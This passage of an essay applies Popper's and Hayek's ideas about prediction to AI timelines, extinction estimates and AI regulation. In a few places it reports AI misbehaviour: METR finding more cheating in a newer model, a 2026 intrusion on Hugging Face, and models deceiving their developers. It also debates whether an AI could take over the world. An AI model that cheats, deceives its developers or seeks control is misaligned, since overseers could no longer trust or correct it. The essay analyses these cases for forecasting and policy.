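Popper replied that ordinary scientific predictions say what will happen if something else does. Water will boil if someone heats the kettle enough. A black market will develop if goods are scarce, the government controls prices and nobody effectively punishes illegal sales. To turn such a claim into an unconditional forecast, one has to establish that its conditions hold. A doctor who has diagnosed scarlet fever can predict a rash, because the diagnosis establishes the condition. A prophet makes an unconditional forecast without doing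 this. The forecast may have come from a dream, and it may still come true by accident.

For a long-range forecast, the conditions also have to keep holding. Popper thought we can count on this only in systems that are isolated, stationary and repetitive. The solar system is one, because vast empty space shields it from outside interference, and the life cycles of organisms come close. Some things in history repeat, such as the way new tyrannies arise, but Popper thought its most striking developments do not.

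Popper made a related point about trends in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). In a passage that the blog Farnam Street quotes, he says that a trend lasts only as long as certain initial conditions do, and that these conditions may themselves be trends. For example, the world's population was growing by about 2% a year in the late 1960s. At that rate, it would have passed ten billion by 2023, but it was only about eight billion because birth rates had fallen.

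### Predicting future knowledge

In the preface to the 1957 book, Popper adds an argument that seems to apply directly to AI. The growth of knowledge influences the course of history, and nobody can predict by rational methods what people will come to know, because anyone who could state a future discovery today would already have made it. So nobody can predict the course of history. But according to the passage in Naimisha Forest's *Can we predict the future course of history?*, Popper considered this argument "perfectly compatible" with social predictions that certain developments will follow under certain conditions.

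The philosopher David Gordon, in Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History*, objects that the second step is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means what people will know later but don't know now, nobody knows it now. He compares Popper to a professor who tells his students they can't know the answers to questions whose answers they don't know. The professor is right, but that doesn't show the exam contains any such questions. Gordon would bet that unforeseen discoveries will shape history, but he regards this as a conjecture from past experience.

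Gordon is right about the logic. He also mentions, but doesn't pursue, the reply that people in the early twentieth century predicted television without knowing how to build one. This reply is more useful for AI because it separates the kind of outcome from its details, as Hayek did. A forecaster can predict that AI systems will complete longer tasks without knowing which discoveries will make that possible. Popper's argument doesn't exclude such a forecast, but the forecaster still needs a reason to think that the discoveries will keep coming at a certain rate.

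### METR's trend

METR's chart of time horizons, based mostly on software tasks, is an attempt to measure that rate. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the length of task that the best models complete with a 50% success rate has doubled every 196 days since 2019. The doubling time was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024.

The choice of period matters a great deal. Suppose a forecaster wants to predict when a model will be able to do a working month of such work, about 167 hours. METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, at 320 minutes, so it has to double about five more times. At 89 days per doubling, that happens in February 2027. At 131 days it happens in September 2027, and at 196 days in July 2028. All three dates assume that a past rate will continue, and they differ only in the period used to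 measure that rate.

The choice of tasks also affects the estimates. When METR expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Mainly because of such changes, the estimated doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131.

Errors in the human completion times seem to matter less. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results to allow for uncertainty in those times. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, though the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error of that size is about 1.2 doublings, which would move the date for month-long tasks by less than four months at the fastest rate. ErnestScribbler could not test whether stronger people attempted the harder tasks, a bias that could change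 the doubling time.

No such check can show when the trend will end. On its page for *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR says it fits an exponential curve because a straight line fitted worse and nothing had shown growth slowing down. It adds that the early part of an S-shaped curve looks like an exponential, so small differences in the data can give wildly different estimates of where the curve will level off. METR also warns that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. A forecast of month-long tasks was therefore well beyond what METR could check at the time.

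By Popper's standard, a forecaster should name the conditions that keep a trend going. The LessWrong post *METR time horizons* does this by forecasting that the recent fast growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of spending on computation. This forecast could turn out false, and if it did, we would learn something about what drives the trend.

There is some evidence that another condition has already changed. In November 2026 METR reported on an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's estimate that since October 2025 the company's scores on an index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic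 no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, but stressed that this figure was very uncertain. If METR is right, the older trend depended on people doing nearly all the research.

That finding has serious limits. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgment. The index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement. METR saw no major obstacle to continued progress over the next twelve months, but said it lacked confidence in this conclusion.

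A trend on easily checked tasks may also be a poor guide to progress on other work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's newer measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, METR had added longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse where the work required judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of them useful. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses OpenAI's internal data to argue that the length of real research tasks OpenAI's models complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's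 chart predict.

### The AI 2027 scenario

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed story in which a fictional company fully automates coding in 2027 and reaches superintelligence within the year. Kokotajlo had written a similar scenario in 2021. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* praises the earlier scenario's accuracy but lists some errors. For example, Kokotajlo expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024, but it did so in late 2022.

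In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that a detailed story gives people specific hypotheses to examine, even if any one of them is unlikely. This is Popper's trade-off between content and probability. A story with twenty independent details, each 80% likely, has only about a 1% chance of being entirely right, so one wrong detail is weak evidence about the rest.

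*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) estimates that measurable progress in 2025 went at about 65% of the pace predicted in the AI 2027 scenario. The predicted score on a well-known set of programming problems was 85% by mid-2025, and the best model got 74.5%. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. If progress continued at 65% of the predicted pace, the step from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The paper moves this to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 to allow for slower growth in computation and staff.

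The 65% figure is an average across categories, which the authors preferred because seven of the 15 predictions concern computation. Taken individually, the predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Progress in time horizons was at either 66% or 104% of the predicted pace, depending on whether it is compared with the curve originally published, which contained an error, or the much flatter corrected one.

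Grading by speed also makes the scenario hard to refute, since a slow year only lowers the multiplier and moves the later events back. The authors say that one should first check whether events are "veering off in a different direction entirely". That check would be stricter if they stated in advance how slow the pace would have to be, or which events would have to fail to happen, for them to abandon the scenario. One candidate for such an event is China merging its AI projects and making computation a top priority, which happens by mid-2026 in the scenario. AI Futures Project wrote in its August 2026 update that this had apparently not happened.

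The same update raised the estimated pace to between 70% and 90%. At 75%, a company would have an "automated coder" by mid-2027, meaning it would rather fire all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median forecast for an automated coder had already moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

His simplest calculation shows how much such dates depend on guesses. He estimates that AI currently makes software engineers at AI companies twice as fast, that the gain (the speedup minus 1) doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to a speedup of 20. The gain then has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, and gives a date of spring 2028. But he treats a present speedup of 1.04 as roughly the lowest plausible value, and from there the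 gain needs almost nine doublings, which moves the date to spring 2030.

Kokotajlo found it encouraging that three methods, based on this speedup, time horizons and company revenue, gave similar dates. The agreement would be stronger evidence if different people had chosen the numbers. The authors tried not to look at the results while choosing them, but admit that they may have been subconsciously biased toward their existing views.

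Popper's argument about knowledge suggests that these models are most likely to go wrong where they predict new knowledge. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra built a well-known model of when AI would transform the world, based partly on future spending, the price of computation and improvements in training methods. According to a later assessment, quoted in a comment on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Cotra came close on spending and prices but assumed that methods would improve by about 30% a year, when the real figure was about 200%. Over five years, the first rate gives a factor of less than 4 and the second a factor of 243. The large error was therefore in the part that concerned new knowledge, though one case doesn't show that this always happens.

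### Assuming that the condition holds

The August update also changed what the forecasts mean. Some of the authors had been assuming that nothing would slow AI down, while their supplementary materials implied that they had allowed for slowdowns. The authors now state that all their forecasts are conditional on progress going as fast as is technically feasible. This moves the forecasts from prophecy toward conditional prediction, but it also gives the authors an excuse if the dates pass. Amodei has called for AI companies to slow down together, and several other companies have supported him. If they do slow down and the automated coder arrives late, that won't count against the forecast, and nobody will be able to observe how fast progress would otherwise have been. The authors could reduce this problem by saying in advance what would show that the condition had failed, such as a long pause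 in training at the leading company.

A conditional claim becomes a prophecy when someone treats its condition as certain to be met by some date. Suppose someone puts the chance of catastrophe at 80% if anyone builds superintelligence, and then forecasts an 80% chance of catastrophe by 2030. This assumes that superintelligence will be built by then. If the chance of that is only 25%, the chance of a catastrophe of this kind by 2030 is at most 20%. If 2030 arrives without superintelligence, the forecast has failed but the original claim remains untested. Critics may wrongly treat the original claim as refuted, and its defenders may move the date without saying which of their two assumptions was wrong.

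In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi comes close to prophecy but keeps his forecast conditional. He infers from METR's Anthropic report that, on a "naive extrapolation", AI may be less than a year from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their successors without people. He thinks this would probably kill everyone if it happened so quickly. But he adds that companies could stop, the estimates could be wrong and obstacles could appear, and repeating the date without these qualifications would turn his forecast into a prophecy.

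A prophecy can still be easy to test. Anthropic predicted that very powerful AI would arrive by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* defined this prediction precisely enough that it could be proved wrong, and put its probability at about 6%. If early 2027 passes without such AI, we will know that the forecast was wrong but not why, so Redwood Research also wanted predictions about the stages in between, which would show where events departed from the forecast.

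### Asking the experts

Expert surveys avoid this problem only in part, because they collect dates without the reasoning behind them. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, assuming science continues without disruption. A similar survey a year earlier had given 2060. For full automation of every occupation, the 2023 forecast did not reach 50% until 2116. The two questions are close in meaning, so the 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view of what they were forecasting.

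Surveys about the near future are easier to grade. AI Futures Project notes that respondents to a survey of forecasts for 2025 expected a score of 88% on the programming problems by the end of the year, but the actual score was 81%. They also underestimated the combined revenue of leading AI companies by about half. A good record on such questions doesn't necessarily carry over to distant ones. Epoch AI points out in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* that two people can expect the same benchmark scores and still disagree about when AI will match people, because one of them thinks the benchmarks measure little that matters.

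### Probabilities of extinction

Published probabilities of human extinction are the hardest forecasts to test. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should not rely on these probabilities. A forecaster can justify a probability with past cases, a theory or a record of good judgment, and Narayanan and Kapoor think all three fail here.

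Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from records of many similar drivers, but there are no past cases of extinction by AI. titotal's *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* points out that a trend fitted to the few deaths AI has caused so far would probably give a tiny risk, but would describe current systems instead of the future ones that people worry about. Astronomers can use theory to estimate the risk from asteroids, because they have seen thousands of small impacts and can calculate how often large ones should occur and how much damage they would do. Nobody has a comparable theory of losing control of AI, and Carlsmith's estimate rests on judgment.

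Forecasters are left to rely on judgment. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%. The median among "superforecasters", people with excellent records on other questions, was 0.38%. A quarter of the experts said 12% or more, and a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures close to zero. The participants spent months trying to persuade each other, but few changed their minds.

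Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record can't settle such a disagreement. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one of them never reports less than 1%. If events of every probability are equally common, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show from a standard score that this forecaster is worse. Looking only at the forecasts of exactly 1% would take far fewer, about 3,000 of them, because those events would occur half as often as predicted. But the broader point still holds, because skill at predicting other rare events may not carry over to extinction.

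Molly Hickman, who works for the forecasting site Metaculus, replied in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that assigning probabilities to rare events is useful and can help with policy. According to a summary posted below her essay, explicit numbers let people track who consistently predicts AI progress well. In the tournament, for example, the superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. This is only one question, but it gives some reason to doubt Narayanan and Kapoor's advice that anyone who uses the extinction figures at all should prefer the superforecasters'.

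The two sides are closer than their titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones if the milestones are meaningful. They agreed with a Metaculus forecast that gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, but thought it hardly mattered for policy because the question defined parity by performance on exams. Hickman's argument about keeping score works for such milestones but not for extinction.

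A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay raised a problem that neither side's argument resolves. An estimate of asteroid risk can leave out human action, because an asteroid is on course for Earth or not, whatever people do. AI risk has no such baseline, because companies both build the systems and try to make them obedient. A single probability of extinction by 2100 therefore mixes a guess about the technology with a guess about how people will respond, partly to such forecasts. If governments were alarmed by a forecast of 12% and prevented a disaster, the forecast would later look exaggerated. Forecasters could instead give one probability assuming companies carry on as they are and another assuming a specific change, such as a limit on the size of training runs.

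## Using pattern predictions to decide on policy

A government that wants to limit training runs has to predict the limit's effects, though it cannot know the particulars. Hayek faced a similar problem in 1974, when inflation was high in most Western countries and economists disagreed about how to stop it. In his Nobel lecture, he used a pattern prediction to argue for a policy.

### Unemployment after inflation

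Hayek blamed the inflation on the theory that employment rises and falls with total spending. Governments had tried to prevent unemployment by keeping spending high because they believed this theory. He conceded that it probably had stronger quantitative evidence than any rival, but he thought it was false. In his view, economists had accepted it because they could measure employment and total spending, and they ignored causes they couldn't measure.

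In Hayek's account, people lose their jobs when workers are in different industries from the ones where buyers are spending, usually because monopolies or governments have fixed prices and wages. Suppose buyers want fewer ships and more trucks. If wages were free to change, they would rise in truck factories and fall in shipyards until enough workers had moved. If wages are fixed, the shipyards lay people off and the truck factories can't offer enough to attract them. No economist can calculate which wages would employ everyone, but Hayek said his theory would be refuted if a general rise in wages caused no unemployment while the money supply stayed constant.

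That test would not separate his theory from its main rival. Keynesians would also expect unemployment in that case, because a fixed amount of money buys less when wages and prices are higher. The condition is also rare, since central banks almost never hold the money supply constant.

Hayek also forecast that unemployment was bound to return as soon as inflation stopped accelerating. He reasoned that new money creates jobs at the particular points where it enters the economy, and that these jobs last only while the quantity of money keeps growing, perhaps only while it grows ever faster.

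Central banks ended the inflation in the early 1980s. In the United States, inflation fell from 13.5% in 1980 to 3.2% in 1983, and unemployment rose from 5.8% in 1979 to 9.7% in 1982. In Britain, unemployment more than doubled, to almost 12% in 1984. Hayek had correctly forecast that ending inflation would raise unemployment, but most of his rivals expected the same. Keynesians predicted that tight money would cut spending and jobs. Milton Friedman had argued in 1968 that slowing inflation raises unemployment until people get used to the lower rate. Economists such as Thomas Sargent disagreed, because they thought a government could end inflation with little unemployment if the public believed its promises. But they could reply that the public had not believed Britain's announced targets.

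The recovery did not decide between the two theories either. American unemployment fell to 5.3% by 1989, while inflation stayed below 5%. Friedman's theory predicts this, and Hayek's allows it once workers have moved to other industries, but Hayek never said how long that should take.

Job vacancies offer a better test. If unemployment comes mainly from workers being in the wrong industries, other industries should have many unfilled jobs when unemployment is high. In 1986 Katharine Abraham and Lawrence Katz reported that vacancies in the United States had generally fallen when unemployment rose, which fits a general fall in spending better. A defender of Hayek could answer that the industries that needed to grow had not yet started hiring, but would then have to specify when that hiring should begin.

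The doubt about Hayek's explanation affects only some of his advice. Both his theory and Friedman's imply that a government that keeps inflation accelerating only postpones the unemployment. But Hayek's objection to raising spending during a slump depends on his claim about misplaced workers, which the evidence supports less well.

### The gardener and the craftsman

Hayek drew a general lesson from the failure of employment policy. An authority that believes it has collected all the scattered facts behind prices will ask for power over other people so that it can act on those facts. Even if that power is not bad in itself, Hayek thought using it would probably interfere with the market, which uses the facts better than any planner can. He concluded that people should provide suitable conditions for society to grow, as a gardener does for plants, rather than shape it as a craftsman shapes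 an object.

This conclusion does not follow from ignorance alone. If nobody can predict the details of a market, nobody can predict in detail what a new rule will do to it either, and the rule might help. Hayek also has to claim that markets usually work well when left alone and that interference usually makes them worse. This claim is itself a pattern prediction, and it holds only under certain conditions. The market price of a factory's goods, for instance, doesn't reflect the harm its smoke does to the neighbors.

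Gardeners weed, prune and water without knowing where each leaf will grow. In *The Theory of Complex Phenomena*, Hayek wrote that understanding how a kind of pattern arises can be an important guide to action, and sometimes a reason not to act. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), he accepted laws that ban certain poisons or limit working hours, because competition can continue under them.

*F. A. Hayek, Complexity Pioneer* argues that Hayek was consistent because he judged interventions by whether they let society become more complex. This test can be hard to apply. For example, a law that requires one shape of electrical plug reduces the variety of plugs, but it probably increases the variety of appliances that people can buy.

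### *The Limits to Growth*

In his lecture, Hayek also attacked *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report that Donella Meadows and colleagues wrote for the Club of Rome, an international group of business people, officials and scientists. Their computer model of population, food, industry, pollution and natural resources predicted that if existing trends continued, growth would end within a hundred years, probably in a sudden collapse. Hayek complained that the media had given the report enormous publicity but said nothing of the devastating criticism from experts. He saw this as an example of how people can misuse the prestige of science.

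*The Limits to Growth* claimed less precision than Hayek's complaint suggests. It states that its graphs are not exact predictions and show only how the system tends to behave, which makes them pattern predictions by Hayek's own standard.

The more serious criticism was that the model left out important responses to scarcity. Suppose a mineral would last 250 years at the present rate of use. If use grows by 2% a year, the mineral will run out in about 90 years. But if rising prices also lead manufacturers to use 3% less of it in each product every year, total use will shrink by about 1% a year, and people will never use even half the supply. In 1973 a group at the University of Sussex added steady technical progress to the model, and it no longer produced a collapse. This is Scheall's theory problem, and better measurements of the supply would not have solved it.

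It is too early to tell whether the forecast of collapse is right. In 2021 Gaya Herrington compared the report's scenarios with data and found that two fitted best. One ends in collapse, and in the other technology prevents it. The two hardly differ before the 2020s, so the good fit so far is weak evidence for either.

### Regulators who cannot know enough

Jeffrey Depp, a lawyer at the Committee for Justice, applies Hayek's argument to AI in the International Center for Law & Economics' *Artificial Intelligence, Natural Ignorance*. He thinks neither Washington nor the states can regulate AI effectively, because no regulator knows what AI should become and politicians would gradually turn limited oversight into extensive control. According to his organization's summary, Depp points out that few experts foresaw what people would do with the internet or smartphones. In *Only Markets Can Regulate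 AI*, he says customers already discipline AI companies by leaving those whose products are unreliable or unsafe.

Customers can do this only for faults that they notice and that harm them. An assistant that invents legal cases will lose lawyers as customers. But if an assistant helps a customer break into someone else's computer, the customer is satisfied and the victim has no contract to cancel. The Washington Examiner's *Trusting the market on AI isn’t conservative. It’s dangerous* adds that companies seeking profit will not reliably protect privacy, competition or civil liberties.

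Lynne Kiesling and Yoon-Ho Alex Lee draw a different conclusion from Hayek in Notice & Comment's *Epistemic Humility as a Principle of Adaptive Regulation*. They separate two problems he identified. Existing knowledge is scattered, and an agency can collect some of it by asking the people affected. Other knowledge, such as how companies will respond to a rule, does not exist yet, so consultation cannot supply it. They conclude that agencies should act but treat every rule as provisional, with pilot programs, later reviews and expiry dates. They also recommend that states try different rules. For example, California, Florida and Texas disagree about whether electric utilities should own car charging stations, and Florida changed its position in 2024.

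This answers Depp's argument about knowledge but not his argument about politics. A legislature can automatically renew a law each time it is about to expire, and a temporary agency tends to find reasons to continue. How often this happens is an empirical question that we can't answer by appealing to ignorance about AI.

Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, applies the argument to AI itself. In his 2026 essay *2023*, he says that even a superintelligent AI could not predict exactly where rivers would form on a dry planet that was about to get rain, and would have to wait and see. Much useful knowledge is also not held by any one person. For example, employees of the chipmaker TSMC hold its know-how only collectively. Ball concludes that an AI trying to take over the world would fail, because the attempt requires too much hidden knowledge and too many dealings with unpredictable systems. He therefore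 opposes pauses and bans.

A reader replied that predicting every river is much harder than taking power. Hayek's own account supports this objection, because pattern knowledge that can guide a gardener can also guide an AI. Human conquerors never had complete knowledge of the countries they took over, and a general understanding of armies and governments was often enough. Ball's argument is still a reason to think an overnight takeover is less likely, because experiments and factories take time.

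Ball also expects markets to reward alignment, since nobody will trust an assistant with bad judgment. He admits that alignment may become harder once society depends on AI and new models learn about this dependence from their training data.

### Developers who cannot know enough

Other writers use the same kind of ignorance as an argument against building AI. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement that puts the burden of proof on developers. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support for it and scientists broadly agree that developers can do it safely.

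Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, give the most systematic argument for such a burden, though their examples are modified crops and nuclear power. They reserve precaution for risks of ruin, meaning irreversible harm that affects everyone. A gambler can recover from losing half his money but not from losing all of it, because he has nothing left to bet. If an action has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing ruin, taking it 10,000 times gives a 63% chance of ruin, and 50,000 times gives over 99%.

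They also argue that one can tell whether a risk could spread everywhere by studying how the parts of a system connect, without knowing what form the harm would take. Such a judgment is a pattern prediction. They consider small amounts of nuclear power acceptable because an accident stays fairly local, but they would severely limit genetically modified crops because these can crossbreed with wild plants and nobody could then recall them.

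Taleb and colleagues think doubts about the science call for more caution. Suppose a technology's expected effect is +5 on some scale, and anything below 0 is ruin. If forecasting errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the chance of ruin is about 1 in 3.5 million. If the standard deviation is 2, the chance is about 1 in 160. By this reasoning, Depp's claim that nobody can foresee what AI will do is a reason to slow down.

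The calculation about repeated risks assumes that the risk stays the same. If it starts at 1 in 10,000 and halves each time people take it, because they learn from experience, the total risk never exceeds 2 in 10,000. Whether AI developers learn that fast is unknown. METR found more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in earlier models, so at least one kind of fault has not steadily declined.

Another problem is that Taleb and colleagues treat ruin as infinitely bad, so that any chance of it outweighs every benefit. But a ban on advanced AI also carries some chance of ruin, for example if AI would have helped stop a deadly pandemic. If both options risk an infinite loss, the calculation gives no reason to prefer either. Treating the loss as finite avoids this problem. Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, defends the more modest rule that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it has to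 be before we can ignore it. A disaster a thousand times worse than another deserves equal attention even at a thousandth of the probability.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has long criticized precaution for looking at only one set of risks. In the Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle*, he argues that a country without nuclear power will probably burn more fossil fuels, which also threaten health and the climate. In *‘We simply do not know’*, he examines maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. An article on the legal website Lawfare recommends this rule for AI.

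Sunstein borrows an example in which one option brings either $100 or a bullet, and another either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If nobody knows the odds, the second is clearly sensible, because the most a person can lose by choosing it is $100 and a slap on the wrist, which is little compared with being shot. But eliminating the worst outcomes of AI would also sacrifice large gains in health, wealth and safety. A society that faced twenty possible catastrophes and spent everything on preventing one would have nothing left for lesser dangers that were almost certain to occur.

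Sunstein accepts precaution in some cases. He asks how much worse the worst outcome is than the alternatives, and how much people give up by avoiding it. Both questions can have rough answers even when the probabilities are unknown. If a real catastrophe is possible and waiting to learn more would be imprudent, he considers strong protective measures reasonable, and he names AI as one such case. The weakness of this advice is that people who disagree about AI also disagree about what they would be giving up.

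### Who is intervening

Both arguments put the burden of proof on whoever intervenes, but they disagree about who that is. Depp thinks it is the government, which would disturb companies and customers who are already adjusting to each other. Supporters of a halt think it is the few companies that are about to disturb people's lives. Tomasik, in *Precautionary Principle vs. Expected Values*, argues that a heavy burden of proof on either side leads to extreme conclusions. There would be almost no rules if regulators had to prove that a rule will work. Requiring developers to prove that a powerful system is safe would likewise leave almost no powerful systems, since nobody can test every situation. Tomasik prefers to weigh probable gains and losses on both sides, and thinks this still justifies great caution about novel, transformative technologies.

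It matters more whether people can undo their mistakes. Suppose that releasing a system brings a gain of 10 if it is safe and a loss of 100 if it is not, with a 5% chance of the loss. Releasing it is worth 4.5 on average. If waiting a year reduces the value of any outcome by 1 but lets the developer learn whether the system is safe, waiting is worth 8.5, because the developer can cancel a dangerous release. If the developer learns nothing during the year, waiting is worth only 3.5. The case for a pause therefore depends on what researchers would learn during it. If the developer could withdraw a bad system at once with a loss of only 10, releasing it immediately would be worth 9, which is more than the 8.5 from waiting.

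OpenAI was able to withdraw its flattering version of GPT-4o within days. A company that publishes a model's weights cannot take back the copies, and nobody could correct an AI that had permanently taken control. Government mistakes also vary in how easily they can be reversed. A legislature can repeal a reporting rule, but an authority strong enough to enforce a worldwide ban might be hard to remove, and Hayek warned about this kind of new power. Deaths that a medicine discovered by AI would have prevented are also permanent.

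Hayek's argument is also about a particular kind of order, in which many people use knowledge that no one else has. The market for uses of AI is an order of this kind. Hospitals, schools and shops are finding out what the systems are good for, and a regulator who tried to choose the uses would know far less than they do. Training a leading model is different because a few companies do it and each plans its own training centrally. Each company also has the results of its safety tests on file, so a regulator can ask for them.

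Once a company releases a model, its faults may reach millions of users. Taleb and colleagues object to modified crops partly because they can become common without first competing for many generations, as a natural mutation must. The same problem limits the experiments that Kiesling and Lee recommend. A state can learn from another's mistakes about charging stations because those mistakes stay in the state that made them. If a state allowed a system that could spread by itself, the other states would share the consequences.

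### Reports, audits and thresholds

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which the governor signed in September 2025, mostly requires developers to disclose information. It applies to developers that use more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train a model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks and how they use outside evaluators, though the law doesn't require outside audits. Developers must report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

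A rule of this kind needs little more than pattern knowledge. A legislator who expects strong optimizers to exploit proxies can require developers to look for cheating and report it. She doesn't have to guess which flaw a model will find. If her expectation is wrong, the reports will show little cheating and developers will have done some unnecessary paperwork.

The list of incidents, however, requires foresight. It covers deaths and injuries from stolen weights or loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, and models that deceive their developer in a way that makes catastrophe more likely. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 injured nobody, so it would probably count only if it met the deception condition. A broader rule requiring developers to report any case where a model broke into a system without permission would clearly cover the attack without anyone having to predict it.

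California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations is a different kind of rule, because its exact number does not come from any theory. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure. Lawmakers use computation partly because they can measure it, and Hayek accused economists of focusing on total spending for the same reason. Computation is a proxy for dangerous abilities, and companies have some reason to stay just below the threshold. The proxy also gets worse as methods improve. If the computation needed to reach a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today will need about 4 × 10²⁴ in three years, which is below both thresholds.

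A numerical threshold also fits Hayek's view that governments should act by fixed rules announced in advance. A developer can calculate before training whether the law will apply, while a rule for "dangerous models" would leave this to an official's judgment. The threshold does little harm if it only determines who must file reports. If it determined who may build a model, a tenfold error would matter a great deal, and the lawmakers would be acting like Hayek's craftsman.

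Audits fall between the two. An auditor can check whether a company followed its own safety plan without knowing what a safe model looks like. But if the audit becomes a fixed list of tests, companies will train models to pass them, and a good result will mean less each year. Auditors can reduce this problem by changing the tests and keeping some secret.

Kiesling and Lee's advice to review rules regularly is hard to apply to catastrophic risks. California requires a yearly review of the law's definitions, but reviewers learn almost nothing from a year without a catastrophe, since one was unlikely with or without the law. They need events that happen often enough to count, such as unauthorized access during tests. But a company that looks harder for these events will find more of them. If incidents fall from 40 to 20, the models may be behaving better or the company may have halved its monitoring,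 so the law would have to make developers report how many runs they checked as well as what they found.
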